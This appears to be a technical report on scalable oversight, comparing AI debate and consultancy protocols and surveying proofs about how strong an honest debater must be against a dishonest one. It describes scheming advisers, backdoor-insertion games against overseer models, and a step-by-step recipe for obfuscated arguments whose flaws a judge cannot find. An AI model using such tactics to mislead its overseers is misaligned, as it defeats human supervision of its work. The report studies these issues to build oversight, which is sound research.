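# Equal and Unequal Strength of Honest and Dishonest Sides in AI Oversight Protocols

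## Debate, consultancy and what it means for two sides to be equally strong

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot check unaided. Suppose a company asks a language model to audit a large program for security holes, and the model returns a forty-page report concluding that the program is safe to release. The manager who has to sign off can't follow most of the report, and outside experts would need months. The manager could give the audit to a second copy of the same model, or to an older, weaker model that the company already trusts, and ask it to argue that the program is unsafe. Or the manager could question only the model that wrote the audit, and then decide.

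Most experiments have studied the first option, with two copies of one model. "Equally strong" can mean several things, and how far the results apply to a weaker opponent, or to no opponent, depends on which meaning is used.

### Debate and consultancy

The proposal to have two AI systems argue in front of a human goes back to OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018). In its example, two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where to go on vacation. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until it reaches a claim small enough for the human to judge. OpenAI suggested training the agents by self-play, in which a system improves by playing against itself, as the Go program AlphaGo Zero did.

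Later experiments turned this into a fixed format. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) took questions with two candidate answers and assigned two models one answer each to defend. In each of three rounds, the models wrote their arguments simultaneously, seeing only what the other had written in earlier rounds. A *judge*, the weaker person or model who must decide which answer is right, then read the transcript and chose. In this report, *debate* means this format. The *honest side* is the adviser defending the correct answer, and the *dishonest side* is the adviser defending an incorrect one. The labels don't depend on what either adviser believes, so an adviser who is sincerely mistaken still counts as the dishonest side.

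*Consultancy* uses one adviser instead of two. A single model argues for one answer, and the judge may question it before deciding. The score of a judge who always believes the consultant depends on who picks that answer. In the assigned form, the experimenter does. Khan and colleagues ran each question twice, once with the consultant defending the correct answer and once with it defending the incorrect one, so such a judge scores exactly 50%. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposed the form of that name, in which the model picks the answer it will defend and the same judge scores whatever the model would have scored alone.

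Judge accuracy can make consultancy look too strong when the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, illustrate this with a deliberately silly protocol in which the judge always believes the consultant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the correct answer on more than 90% of a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, so the protocol scores very well on judge accuracy even though it provides no oversight. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that consultancy can look artificially weak when the answer is assigned, because the consultant must sometimes defend an answer it would never have endorsed.

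Roger had a reason to expect open consultancy to work even with a scheming adviser, one that would rather mislead the judge. If training rewards the adviser for convincing the judge, and the truth is easier to argue, the schemer gets more reward by arguing for the truth. This reasoning fails when the judge finds the correct and incorrect answers equally convincing. The schemer can then argue for the wrong answer every time without losing reward, whereas random assignment would make it argue for the correct answer half the time.

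Debate also has an open form, introduced in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). One debater defends the answer it would have given anyway, and the other has to oppose it. This is the closest match to the audit with an opponent, where the first model has already chosen "safe" and whoever replies is assigned "unsafe".

### The judge gap and the side gap

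The *judge gap* is the difference in ability or information between the judge and the advisers. The *side gap* is the difference in strength between the honest and dishonest sides, which is zero when they are matched. The manager who can't read the forty pages faces a judge gap. Swapping the copy for the older trusted model adds a side gap but doesn't make the manager any better at reading the audit.

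Researchers have created a judge gap in many ways, and each of the following studies did so by manipulating the judge. Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a short story and hid it from the judge. Kenton and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro for both debaters in their main experiments and tried weaker models as judges, down to Gemma 7B. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave the debaters a calculator but not the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue before human non-experts and before eight language models of very different sizes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a model on another model's verdicts and deliberately weakened the judge to see whether extra rounds of argument would compensate.

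Tests of this kind usually follow a design called sandwiching. A judge weaker than the model tries to get correct work out of it, and a stronger reference, such as a panel of experts or an answer key, is used to score the work. According to *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), success is measured by how close the results under non-expert supervision come to those under expert supervision.

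The vocabulary of the field makes the two gaps easy to confuse, since "strong" and "weak" nearly always compare the debaters with the judge. Khan and colleagues list three regimes for debate experiments: capability asymmetric, information asymmetric and symmetric. All three describe debaters relative to judges, and the list has no entry for debaters who differ from each other. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, study games between "capability-mismatched players", which sounds like a clever liar facing a plodding truth-teller. In their debate game, though, the judge plays the overseer and both debaters count as the adversary. Anyone who takes their debate results as the odds for an honest debater against a stronger dishonest one has the wrong gap. (Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues did also run *cross-play*, meaning debates between different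 models, but mainly to rate the debaters. Their headline accuracies come from evenly matched pairs.)

For the audit, the possible arrangements look like this.

| Arrangement | In the audit case | Side gap | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sides | A copy of the author replies | Zero, at least in ability | The truth must be easier to argue |
| Stronger dishonest side | The audit is wrong, and an older, weaker model attacks it | Favours the wrong answer | The advantage of truth must outweigh the author's lead in skill |
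| Stronger honest side | The audit is right, and an older, weaker model attacks it | Favours the right answer | The judge must follow the better argument |
| One adviser alone | Nobody replies | None to measure | The judge's own questions must expose any error |

The second and third rows involve the same two models. Which row applies depends on whether the audit is right, which is what the manager is trying to find out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the newer model wins 90% of its debates against the older one when it has the correct answer and 70% when it has the incorrect one. The judge is then right 90% of the time when the newer model is honest and 30% of the time when it isn't. If the two cases are equally common, the judge is right 60% of the time on average. That is better than a coin toss, but the average doesn't show that the judge is usually wrong when the newer model is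 dishonest, which is the case that matters most for safety.

### Four kinds of strength

The easiest kind of strength to increase is computing power, the amount of calculation a side can use to make its case. Khan and colleagues varied it with best-of-N sampling, in which the debater writes N drafts of an argument and a second model selects the most persuasive. A Claude 2.1 debater that writes four drafts has the same training and has read the same story as one that writes a single draft, but it uses more computation on each argument and wins more often. The disparity can be enormous in mathematical work. The 2018 debate theorem assumes optimal play by both sides, while a later protocol, as Elasky and colleagues summarise it, requires only polynomial computation (an amount that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size) from the honest debater, against a dishonest debater with exponential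 resources.

Knowledge can also differ between copies of a model, because they need not have seen the same things. In one of the games that Engels and colleagues ran, a model inserts a hidden flaw, called a backdoor, into a working program, and an overseer model then inspects the code. If the same model plays both parts, the two sides have equal ability, but only the copy that inserted the backdoor has the information about which line contains it. The same imbalance could easily arise in the audit if the model that wrote it also wrote some of the program.

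Even when both sides have the same knowledge, one may have a harder job than the other. A dishonest debater can offer an *obfuscated argument*, a long false argument whose flaw neither side can find with reasonable effort. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the opponent can then only guess at random where the flaw is. In classic debate formats, a debater who can't identify a flaw loses the point, which is why *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats such arguments as a way for the dishonest side to force a draw.

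Persuasiveness is the ability to win over a judge with the material at hand. Researchers usually report it as an *Elo rating*, borrowed from chess: each debater gets a number, fitted so that the differences between numbers predict win rates. If debaters A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The 10 and the 400 are arbitrary conventions from chess. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and a 200-point lead means a win rate of 76%. In Khan and colleagues' ratings, GPT-4-Turbo led GPT-3.5-Turbo by almost exactly 200 points (141 to −60), although both had the full story and used the best of sixteen drafts. Going from one draft to four raised Claude 2.1's rating by 79 points, which predicts a win rate of about 61% against the single-draft version.

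These ratings came from model judges and may not hold for other judges, because a gap in persuasiveness between two sides always depends on who is judging. When Khan and colleagues tested the four-draft Claude 2.1 and the sixteen-draft GPT-3.5-Turbo with human judges, the results for the two were very similar, even though their ratings differed by 139 points.

Khan and colleagues also gave each debater two separate ratings, one for when it defends the correct answer and one for when it defends the incorrect answer. The difference is the *correct-side advantage*, and it shows what the side gap is up against. Between two copies, skill cancels and only this advantage remains in the exponent, so an advantage of 100 points means that the judge picks the right answer 64% of the time. Now make the dishonest debater 200 points more skilled. The honest side goes from 100 points ahead to 100 points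 behind, and the judge is right 36% of the time. (The figures are illustrative, and the sum assumes that the advantage stays at 100 points when the debaters change.)

Copies of a model are least likely to share the last kind of strength, willingness to argue. Developers tune chat models to be honest, among other things, which may make them argue poorly for a false answer. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, Khan and colleagues found that debaters assigned the wrong answer would often concede, or acknowledge the errors they had introduced to support it. Changing the prompt didn't fix this. If the dishonest side always concedes, the judge will be 100% accurate, but that is no evidence of how well the judge would do against a debater determined to deceive it. In their work with Claude Opus 4.5, Carro and colleagues worried about a milder version of this problem, in which two truthful debaters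 might drift into stating the same position in different words. They therefore required each debater to keep to a consistent position.

An earlier experiment by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, isolates the effect of belief. They asked four models for their stance on 300 moral and opinion questions, five times each, and kept the 145 on which every model's stance stayed the same under rephrasing. The models then debated both sides. All four earned higher Elo ratings when defending their own stance. Surprisingly, a separate model that compared single arguments rated those *against* a model's own stance as clearer and more relevant, so careless writing doesn't explain the lower ratings. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show how often a judge would find the truth. It does suggest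 that a model defending a falsehood it believes would not have the disadvantage of arguing against its own stance, in which case the dishonest side would argue as well as the honest one.

### Why experiments use copies, and why a deployed system might not

Copies have the same underlying ability by construction, so if the honest side wins more often, its greater skill can't be the reason. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues make the point precisely. They score a protocol by how much better an adviser does when it argues for the truth:

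$$\text{score} = \log p_{\top} - \log p_{\bot}$$

Here $p_{\top}$ is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after the adviser argues for it, and $p_{\bot}$ is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after the adviser argues for that instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29. An experimenter normally has to run both cases, including when two debaters differ. But when identical debaters speak simultaneously, swapping their sides produces the same transcript, so $p_{\bot}$ equals $1 - p_{\top}$ and the judge's accuracy is enough to calculate the score.

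Using two copies of the same model is also practical, since the experimenter has only one model to run and both sides can work from the same prompt. Khan and colleagues advise against giving the dishonest side special instructions to deceive. Honesty-tuned models tend to give up when they receive such instructions, and differences in behaviour between the sides can show the judge which one is dishonest. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows which side should get the deceptive prompt. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) still follows the convention, defining judge accuracy on a debate between two identical copies.

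Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), however, observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that the overseer of a deployed model is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as in consultancy. In their example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks selected speakers and rooms against fixed records. This is closer to open consultancy, because the model chose its own claim. Adding an opponent would also take more computation, and OpenAI warned in 2018 that debate might lose out to less safe methods that need less.

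A developer willing to run an opposing debater may still not want to use a copy of the same model. If the developer fears that its newest model deceives, it has the same reason to distrust a copy, and the two copies might not really oppose each other. The models it trusts are likely to be older and weaker. Engels and colleagues base their scheme on that expectation, with trusted models overseeing stronger untrusted ones, which then become the trusted overseers of the next generation. If one of those older models is the opposing debater, the honest side is weaker whenever the newer model lies.

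## Proofs about debate: how strong the honest side must be

The manager signing off on the forty-page audit would like a guarantee that the newer model can't get a false report past the older, weaker one, provided the older one argues honestly. Theorists have proved several guarantees about debate since 2018. They call the debaters *provers*, which are powerful but untrusted parties, and the judge a *verifier*, which is a weak party that checks the provers' claims. Every one of these theorems requires the honest side to have some minimum strength, but hardly any of them limit how strong the dishonest side can be.

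### Debaters with unlimited power

OpenAI's 2018 proposal included a theorem about debaters with unlimited computing power. The judge is an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time. Alice argues that the answer to a question $q$ is yes, Bob argues that it is no, and they take turns making statements. Alice can force a win if

$$\exists a_1\, \forall b_1\, \exists a_2\, \forall b_2 \cdots \; H(q, a_1, b_1, a_2, b_2, \ldots) = 1$$

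Alice can win the debate if she has an opening statement after which she can answer whatever Bob says, round after round, until the judge sides with her. A judge working alone can settle problems in the class P, which an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. If one adviser offers a solution and the judge only has to check it, the judge can settle problems in the class NP. With a polynomial number of exchanges between two debaters, the judge can settle problems in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

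OpenAI's example of how a debate narrows down such a problem is counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25, and the judge only has time to check one number. Bob objects, so Alice must say how many of her primes lie between 1 and 50. If she gives the true figure, 15, she commits herself to 11 between 51 and 100, where there are only 10. Bob picks that half, and Alice has to split it again. Each split leaves her count too high in at least one half, so Bob can always pick a half with an error, and after six halvings she is defending a single number, say 91. The judge works out that 91 is 7 × 13, and Bob wins. There are $2^n$ numbers of up to $n$ bits, but about $n$ halvings are enough to reach a single one.

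Bob has to know at every split which half contains the false count, so he must be able to count the primes himself. The best method OpenAI cites takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps, or about $10^{30}$ for 200-bit numbers. If Bob can't count the primes and picks halves at random, he has a 1 in 64 chance of reaching 91 even in the tiny case. Otherwise, he ends up in a half where everything Alice says is true, and she wins.

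The dishonest side's strength makes no difference to the theorem. When Bob is the liar, the words "whatever Bob replies" in the formula cover his replies even if he is a million times faster than Alice, and the same holds with the names exchanged when Alice is the liar. So the theorem requires only that the honest side be strong enough for the problem, which may mean exponentially strong, however strong the other side is. OpenAI called the result an analogy and didn't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. It hoped that in real systems "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and treated that as a matter for experiment.

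Later research greatly reduced the judge's work but still assumes all-powerful debaters. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose the question comes down to the output of a circuit with a billion logic gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the 30 bits that identify Bob's gate, plus one bit each for Alice's values of the gate and its two inputs, for a total of 33 bits. The general theorem shows that for any question efficient debate can decide, the number of bits the judge has to read grows only as the logarithm of the question's length.

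### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters have limits, and these can favor the dishonest side even when both sides have the same ones. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people, mostly about physics problems, with human judges. They had found ways to counter several tricks that helped the dishonest side, such as evasive answers and shifting definitions. But they had no counter to the obfuscated argument, which a dishonest debater could often use even when both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong.

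Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find those primes. But the two debaters, Alice and Bob, can each run a quick test that shows a number is composite without revealing any factor, so both know that RSA-2048 is composite. Alice, the dishonest side, argues that it is prime and makes two supporting claims, that it has no factor below some number $X$ and that it has no factor above $X$.

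Bob knows that one of the claims is false, but to identify it he would have to know roughly where a factor lies, and if he could answer that question at every split he could factor the number. The smaller factor is below $2^{1024}$, so Alice can halve the range about 1,024 times. If Bob guesses each time, he reaches the factor with a probability of about $2^{-1024}$, or less than one in $10^{308}$. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, but she doesn't need to, so Bob, the honest debater, loses even though both have the same computing power and knowledge.

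Bob loses even though he can truthfully say that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob can say the same thing about a true argument. Suppose Alice honestly presents a long proof that the primality test works, and Bob replies that one of her steps is false but he can't tell which. The judge checks a step at random and finds it correct, as would almost certainly happen with the false argument too. If the judge sides with the doubter in such cases, no long honest argument can win, but if the judge sides with the person making the argument, a liar wins by making it long enough.

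Barnes and Christiano didn't think that this particular example would fool anyone for long, since an honest debater could explain that mistakes in a short proof are much easier to find than factors of a huge number. The physics arguments worried them more. They could build a flawed argument of this type for every physics question they were studying, and their recipe is simple:

- Choose a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
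- Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it would support your answer if it were true.
- Argue for it in the same way, and repeat.

If the answer is wrong and the debater collects ten such subclaims, about five of them will be false on average. (If they were independent, the chance of all ten being true would be 1 in 1,024.) The debater can then argue from the false subclaims without knowing which they are. Honest arguments on the same questions looked much the same to the judge. Two that were only partly expanded already had around thirty claims each, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest debater.

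According to Barnes and Christiano, if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. These are roughly the ones for which someone could write a proof that a quick randomised check would verify, so debate adds little beyond writing out the proof. In the RSA-2048 case, a side gap of zero would not have been enough for Bob. He would have had to factor the number, while Alice only had to cut a range in half, so he needed to be enormously stronger than she was.

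### Writing out every step

One way to stop obfuscated arguments, used in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to admit only arguments that a debater can write out in full. Suppose the task is to follow instructions that take a million steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Because the instructions determine the result of each step, Bob can follow them himself and point to the first place where his record differs from Alice's.

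Extra computing power doesn't help Alice here if she is lying. If her final answer is wrong, her record contains a step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and Bob finds it by doing the task once. The theorem therefore lets the liar use unlimited computation. For a task with $T$ steps, the honest side needs on the order of $T \log T$ steps, or about 20 million for a million-step task, ignoring constant factors. The method is called *doubly efficient* because both the honest debater and the judge can do their parts with modest computation.

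In another version, Alice doesn't show the whole record. She states what the computation looks like at the halfway point, Bob chooses the half that he believes contains the error, and they repeat this until a single step is left, which takes about twenty rounds for a million steps. This is the same halving as in the debate about primes, except that Bob has enough computing power to run the computation to the halfway point, so he never has to guess.

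Some steps may require human judgment, which the proofs represent as an *oracle*, a source of answers that the debaters and the judge can consult but can't look inside. In the 2023 paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and one instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. People will disagree about which flaws are clear, so Alice states a probability, say 3/4, that a person would call a given study flawed. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 3/4.

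With noisy judgments of this kind, the guarantee is probabilistic. If the claim is true, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 against any opponent. If it is false and Bob is honest, Alice wins with probability at most 2/5. This second bound is the protocol's *soundness*, the guarantee that a false claim will probably fail. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between the two probabilities. The result depends on a number $K$, which measures how much the final answer can change when the probabilities of individual human judgments change slightly. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the task, but it can still be large. For $K = 1$, the constants in the written protocol give about twenty million samples. The theorem describes how the amount of work grows and shouldn't be read as an estimate of the work a real debate would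 take.

The more serious drawback is that the method leaves out many problems. It covers only tasks with a complete record, of polynomial length, that people could check given enough time. Alice's argument about RSA-2048 fails this condition because writing it out in full would mean dealing with about $2^{1024}$ possible factors. But the condition also excludes true claims whose only human-readable justification is too long to write. In the audit, the newer model would have to replace its forty pages with a justification of every part of the program, detailed enough for a patient reader to confirm each one.

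The theorem counts only the effort Alice spends defending a solution, even if she also has to find it herself. It also assumes that the honest side can accurately predict human judgment at every step, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge may overestimate the debaters' ability. The older model in the audit could therefore lose, even with plenty of computing time, if it misjudged which step the manager would reject.

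### Winning without finding the flaw

In the RSA-2048 debate, Bob knew that a factor existed and could have given sensible odds on where it was, but he couldn't use this knowledge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which those odds are enough.

Alice, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities that the subclaims are true, including how their truth values depend on one another, but he doesn't choose a subclaim to attack. Alice chooses one subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks that subclaim down further, and Bob gives probabilities for the new pieces. If those imply that his earlier probability was wrong in the direction she predicted, she gains points, with more points for a bigger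 error. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. For simplicity, assume that exactly one range does, and that it is equally likely to be any of the ten. Bob says exactly one of the ten claims is false and gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't locate the factor either, so she probably picks a range where her claim is true, and Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that range into ten again, his estimates for the smaller ranges will probably be off by about one point. Alice knows his numbers are slightly wrong but can't exploit the errors, so her obfuscated argument gains her almost nothing.

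The same tactic works against some true arguments. If Alice's conclusion needs all of a hundred steps to be right, Bob can cast complete doubt on it by doubting each step by 1%, without being far wrong about any of them. An honest Alice therefore needs a *stable* decomposition. A decomposition has stability $\rho$ if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. The hundred-step argument has $\rho = 100$. An argument that rests on a comfortable majority of studies may have $\rho = 4$, however many studies there are.

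The theorem treats the two honest roles very differently. An honest Alice with a stable decomposition comes out ahead against an estimator of any size, provided that she can answer every subclaim she raises. An honest Bob faces a liar whose power does matter. He needs a number of operations, each of which may call on Alice's own strategy, that grows like

$$\frac{q\, 2^{3q}\, n\, d^2}{\eta^2}$$

where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each split, $n$ the length of the question, $d$ the number of levels and $\eta$ the extra payoff that the theorem still lets a lying Alice collect.

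Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this effort as comparable to the liar's, which is fair as long as Alice splits her claims into very few pieces. The factor $q\,2^{3q}$ is 128 with two pieces, about ten billion with ten, and more than $10^{91}$ with 99. A smaller tolerance $\eta$ also increases the effort. An honest Alice's guaranteed payoff is $1/\rho^{d+1}$, or 1/256 when $\rho = 4$ and there are three levels. For the guarantee to separate honest play from lying, $\eta$ has to be smaller than that payoff, so in this example the term $1/\eta^2$ exceeds 65,000.

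Bob's guarantee doesn't cover the manager's audit. There, the newer model is the natural prover, because it wrote the report, and the older model is the natural estimator. The guarantee holds only if Bob, the estimator, can use somewhat more computation than Alice, so the honest estimator still can't be the weaker side. The protocol does improve on the 2020 work by removing the need to find hidden flaws.

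The guarantee for an honest Bob has two further limits. It holds on average over a set of questions, so Alice could still get away with a false answer to some of them. And Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. The proof fixes her strategy first and then constructs his reply, an arrangement that game theorists call a Stackelberg game, with a leader who commits and a follower who responds. To construct the reply, the proof repeatedly corrects Bob's probabilities wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. Nobody could carry out that procedure, because it needs the true answers at every step. What the proof establishes is that a suitable Bob of limited size exists. (Whether training would find him is a separate problem.)

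The stability condition protects true claims. If Alice's only way to argue a true claim is unstable, she may lose, and the judge will reject a correct claim. An honest Bob's guarantee against a lying Alice doesn't need the condition. The theorem calls for some caution because an earlier version contained an error in how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper dates from July 2026.

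### Paying for a sensitive argument

Those three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen also designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the subclaims, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on that subclaim.

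Their example is a claim that counts as true if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them meet both conditions. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers do, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 must not. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, the probability that he picks one of these is at least 17/66, or about 1/4. He doesn't need to have read any of the papers beforehand.

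Now suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A single bad paper is enough to overturn her majority, so Bob may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it if he checks one paper at random. He would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. If the rules limit sensitivity to 4, Alice loses immediately for making such an argument, even if all 50 papers are sound and the claim is true.

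The general measure is called *fractional block sensitivity*, and it equals the stability number $\rho$ from prover-estimator debate. Bob gives each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i$ of zero or more, as economically as he can, so that every set of mistakes that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1:

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \geq 1 \ \text{ for every overturning set } B$$

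With 66 supporting papers, it takes 17 mistakes to overturn the majority, so Bob can give each paper a weight of 1/17. The total is 66/17, or about 3.9, which Li and colleagues round to 4. With 50 supporting papers, each one needs a weight of 1, and the total is 50. Bob then picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the weights of her mistaken subclaims add up to at least 1 out of a total of $\rho$, so he picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$.

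The advantage grows when an argument has several levels. Suppose the verdict on each paper rests on 99 checks, each check rests on 99 simple questions that a person can answer, and Alice always claims 66 out of 99. The whole argument contains $99^3 = 970{,}299$ simple questions. If Alice's main claim is false, Bob picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/4 at each level, so he catches her with probability at least $1/4^3 = 1/64$. Each run ends with one human judgment, and over 191 independent runs Bob catches her at least once with probability at least 95%. If the rules allowed her to claim 50 out of 99 at every level, his chance of catching her in a single run could drop to 1 in 125,000.

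Bob still has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but he no longer has to know which subclaims are true. The 1 in 64 figure holds against any strategy Alice uses, however powerful she is. An honest Alice wins every run against any Bob, as long as she can answer the subclaims and find a way to split them that stays within the sensitivity limit. In the three-level example, she has to answer 297 subclaims per run. Honest play is therefore a *dominant strategy* for both of them, the best choice whatever the other does. The guarantee applies to each individual question rather than to an average.

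The proof uses repeated runs in place of a strong honest side, but repetition hurts an honest Alice if the judge makes mistakes. The proof assumes that human judgment is always right. If the judge instead wrongly rejected a true answer 1% of the time, an honest Alice would have only about a 15% chance of getting through 191 runs without a wrong rejection. A rule that rejects her claim after one loss wouldn't work with such a judge, and a rule that allowed some losses would need more runs.

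Li and colleagues prove that a stronger Bob can't reduce the number of runs by much. They merge an honest Bob and the judge into a single checker with unlimited computing time and a full view of the argument's structure, and count only how often this checker consults human judgment. If it does so $m$ times, its chances of accepting a true claim and a suitably chosen false one differ by at most $m/\rho^d$. In the three-level example with $\rho = 4$, being right 95% of the time takes at least 58 consultations. The checker has to spread its consultations across the argument, so some set of possible mistakes that would overturn the conclusion always receives at most 1/64 of them, and the false claim is chosen to contain those mistakes.

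The lower bound assumes that the simple questions are all different and that human judgment is a black box. It also counts Bob's own predictions of what a person would say. Doubly-efficient debate could settle the same three-level argument with one human judgment, but only after Bob had worked through all 970,299 questions himself.

The bound is still too large to be practical for RSA-2048. Each halving of the range has a sensitivity of only 2, but 1,024 halvings bring the bound to $2^{1024}$ runs. Long mathematical proofs are also a poor fit because one wrong step can ruin the result, so the sensitivity equals the number of steps. For those, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring a formal proof that the proof checker Lean can verify, and using debate for the fuzzier claims.

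### Whether debate assumes equal ability

It is common to hear that debate only works if the two debaters are equally able. The table sets that statement against the theorems.

| Result | What the honest side needs | What the liar may have | Problems covered | Side gap tolerated in the liar's favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Perfect play, which may take exponential time | Unlimited power | All of PSPACE | Any, if the honest side can play perfectly |
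| Barnes and Christiano, 2020 | More than equality | The same limited power | Long arguments with a hidden flaw | None |
| Doubly-efficient debate, 2023 | About the effort of doing the task | Unlimited power | Tasks with a complete record that people could check | Any |
| Prover-estimator debate, honest prover | Answers to all her subclaims | Unlimited power | Claims with a stable decomposition | Any |
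| Prover-estimator debate, honest estimator | Somewhat more computation than the liar | Limited power | Any decomposition into few pieces, on average over questions | None |
| Li and colleagues, honest Alice | Answers to all her subclaims | Unlimited power | Claims with a decomposition of low sensitivity | Any |
| Li and colleagues, honest Bob | An understanding of the argument's structure, and about $\rho^d$ runs | Unlimited power | False claims, with any decomposition that the rules allow | Any |

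The statement is closest to true for the honest estimator, though even there equal strength isn't quite enough. Elsewhere the honest side only needs a minimum level of strength, however strong its opponent is. If the task has a complete record, an older model that can redo the audit step by step is safe against a newer model of any power. An older model that can't redo it gains nothing from facing an opponent with the same limits, as Barnes and Christiano's debaters found. The proofs don't assume that the two sides are equally strong, although they are in self-play and most experiments.

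We learn much less about persuasiveness from the proofs. Their judge checks a single step or answers a single simple question, and eloquence can't change the result. But it can sway a human or a language model that reads three rounds of argument and then picks a winner. None of the theorems measures the advantage of a debater with 200 extra Elo points, so "any" in the last column means any amount of computing power, given a judge who answers the last small question correctly.

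All of the guarantees assume that one of the debaters follows the honest strategy. This premise is easy to confuse with equal strength, because both are conditions on the pair. Two copies of the newer model have a side gap of zero, but if both are willing to protect a false audit, none of the theorems applies. A much weaker opponent that argues honestly meets the premise, and then it only has to clear the floor.

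Research on outsourced computing states the premise explicitly. In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum consider a client that is too weak to run a program and sends it to several servers. Their protocols guarantee that the client gets the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest, even if all the others lie and the client doesn't know which one is honest. They also built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and tried it on commercial cloud servers.

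*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) applies the idea to choosing the better of two AI models. Suppose the models predict how proteins interact, and checking a prediction takes an expensive laboratory experiment. In the simplest version of the method, the researcher picks a random sample of proteins and asks two provers to report the models' predictions and the true results. If the provers disagree about any value, the researcher checks that one value and from then on believes the prover who was right about it. The researcher needs at most one experiment, because an honest prover never reports a false value and a liar must report at least one to change the outcome.

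Here too, the honest prover must be able to do a minimum amount of work to be useful to the researcher, however weak the liar is. When two models are both almost perfect, the cases on which they differ may be too rare to turn up in a random sample. Canetti and colleagues have a protocol for telling such models apart, but an honest prover with no prior knowledge of the models needs exponentially many queries to follow it. They also prove that, under the standard assumption that certain well-known problems are exponentially hard, any general method requires exponential work, even when the provers can read the models' code.

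## Proofs that need no honest opponent

Every guarantee in the previous section needs a debater who argues honestly, and the manager may not have one. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) look for guarantees that hold when the judge faces a single powerful adviser who may be lying. They find them for some tasks, mainly those where a few wrong answers along the way don't spoil the result. They describe debate as relying on two equally able models, one of them truthful, though the debate theorems require only that one be truthful.

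### How one prover can convince a judge

In an *interactive proof*, the judge questions a single prover, Alice, who can't predict what he will ask. If her claim is true, an honest Alice must be able to get him to accept it. If it is false, she must have no more than a small probability of getting him to accept it, whatever strategy she uses. This second requirement, called soundness, depends on Bob in a debate, but here it depends on the judge's own questions.

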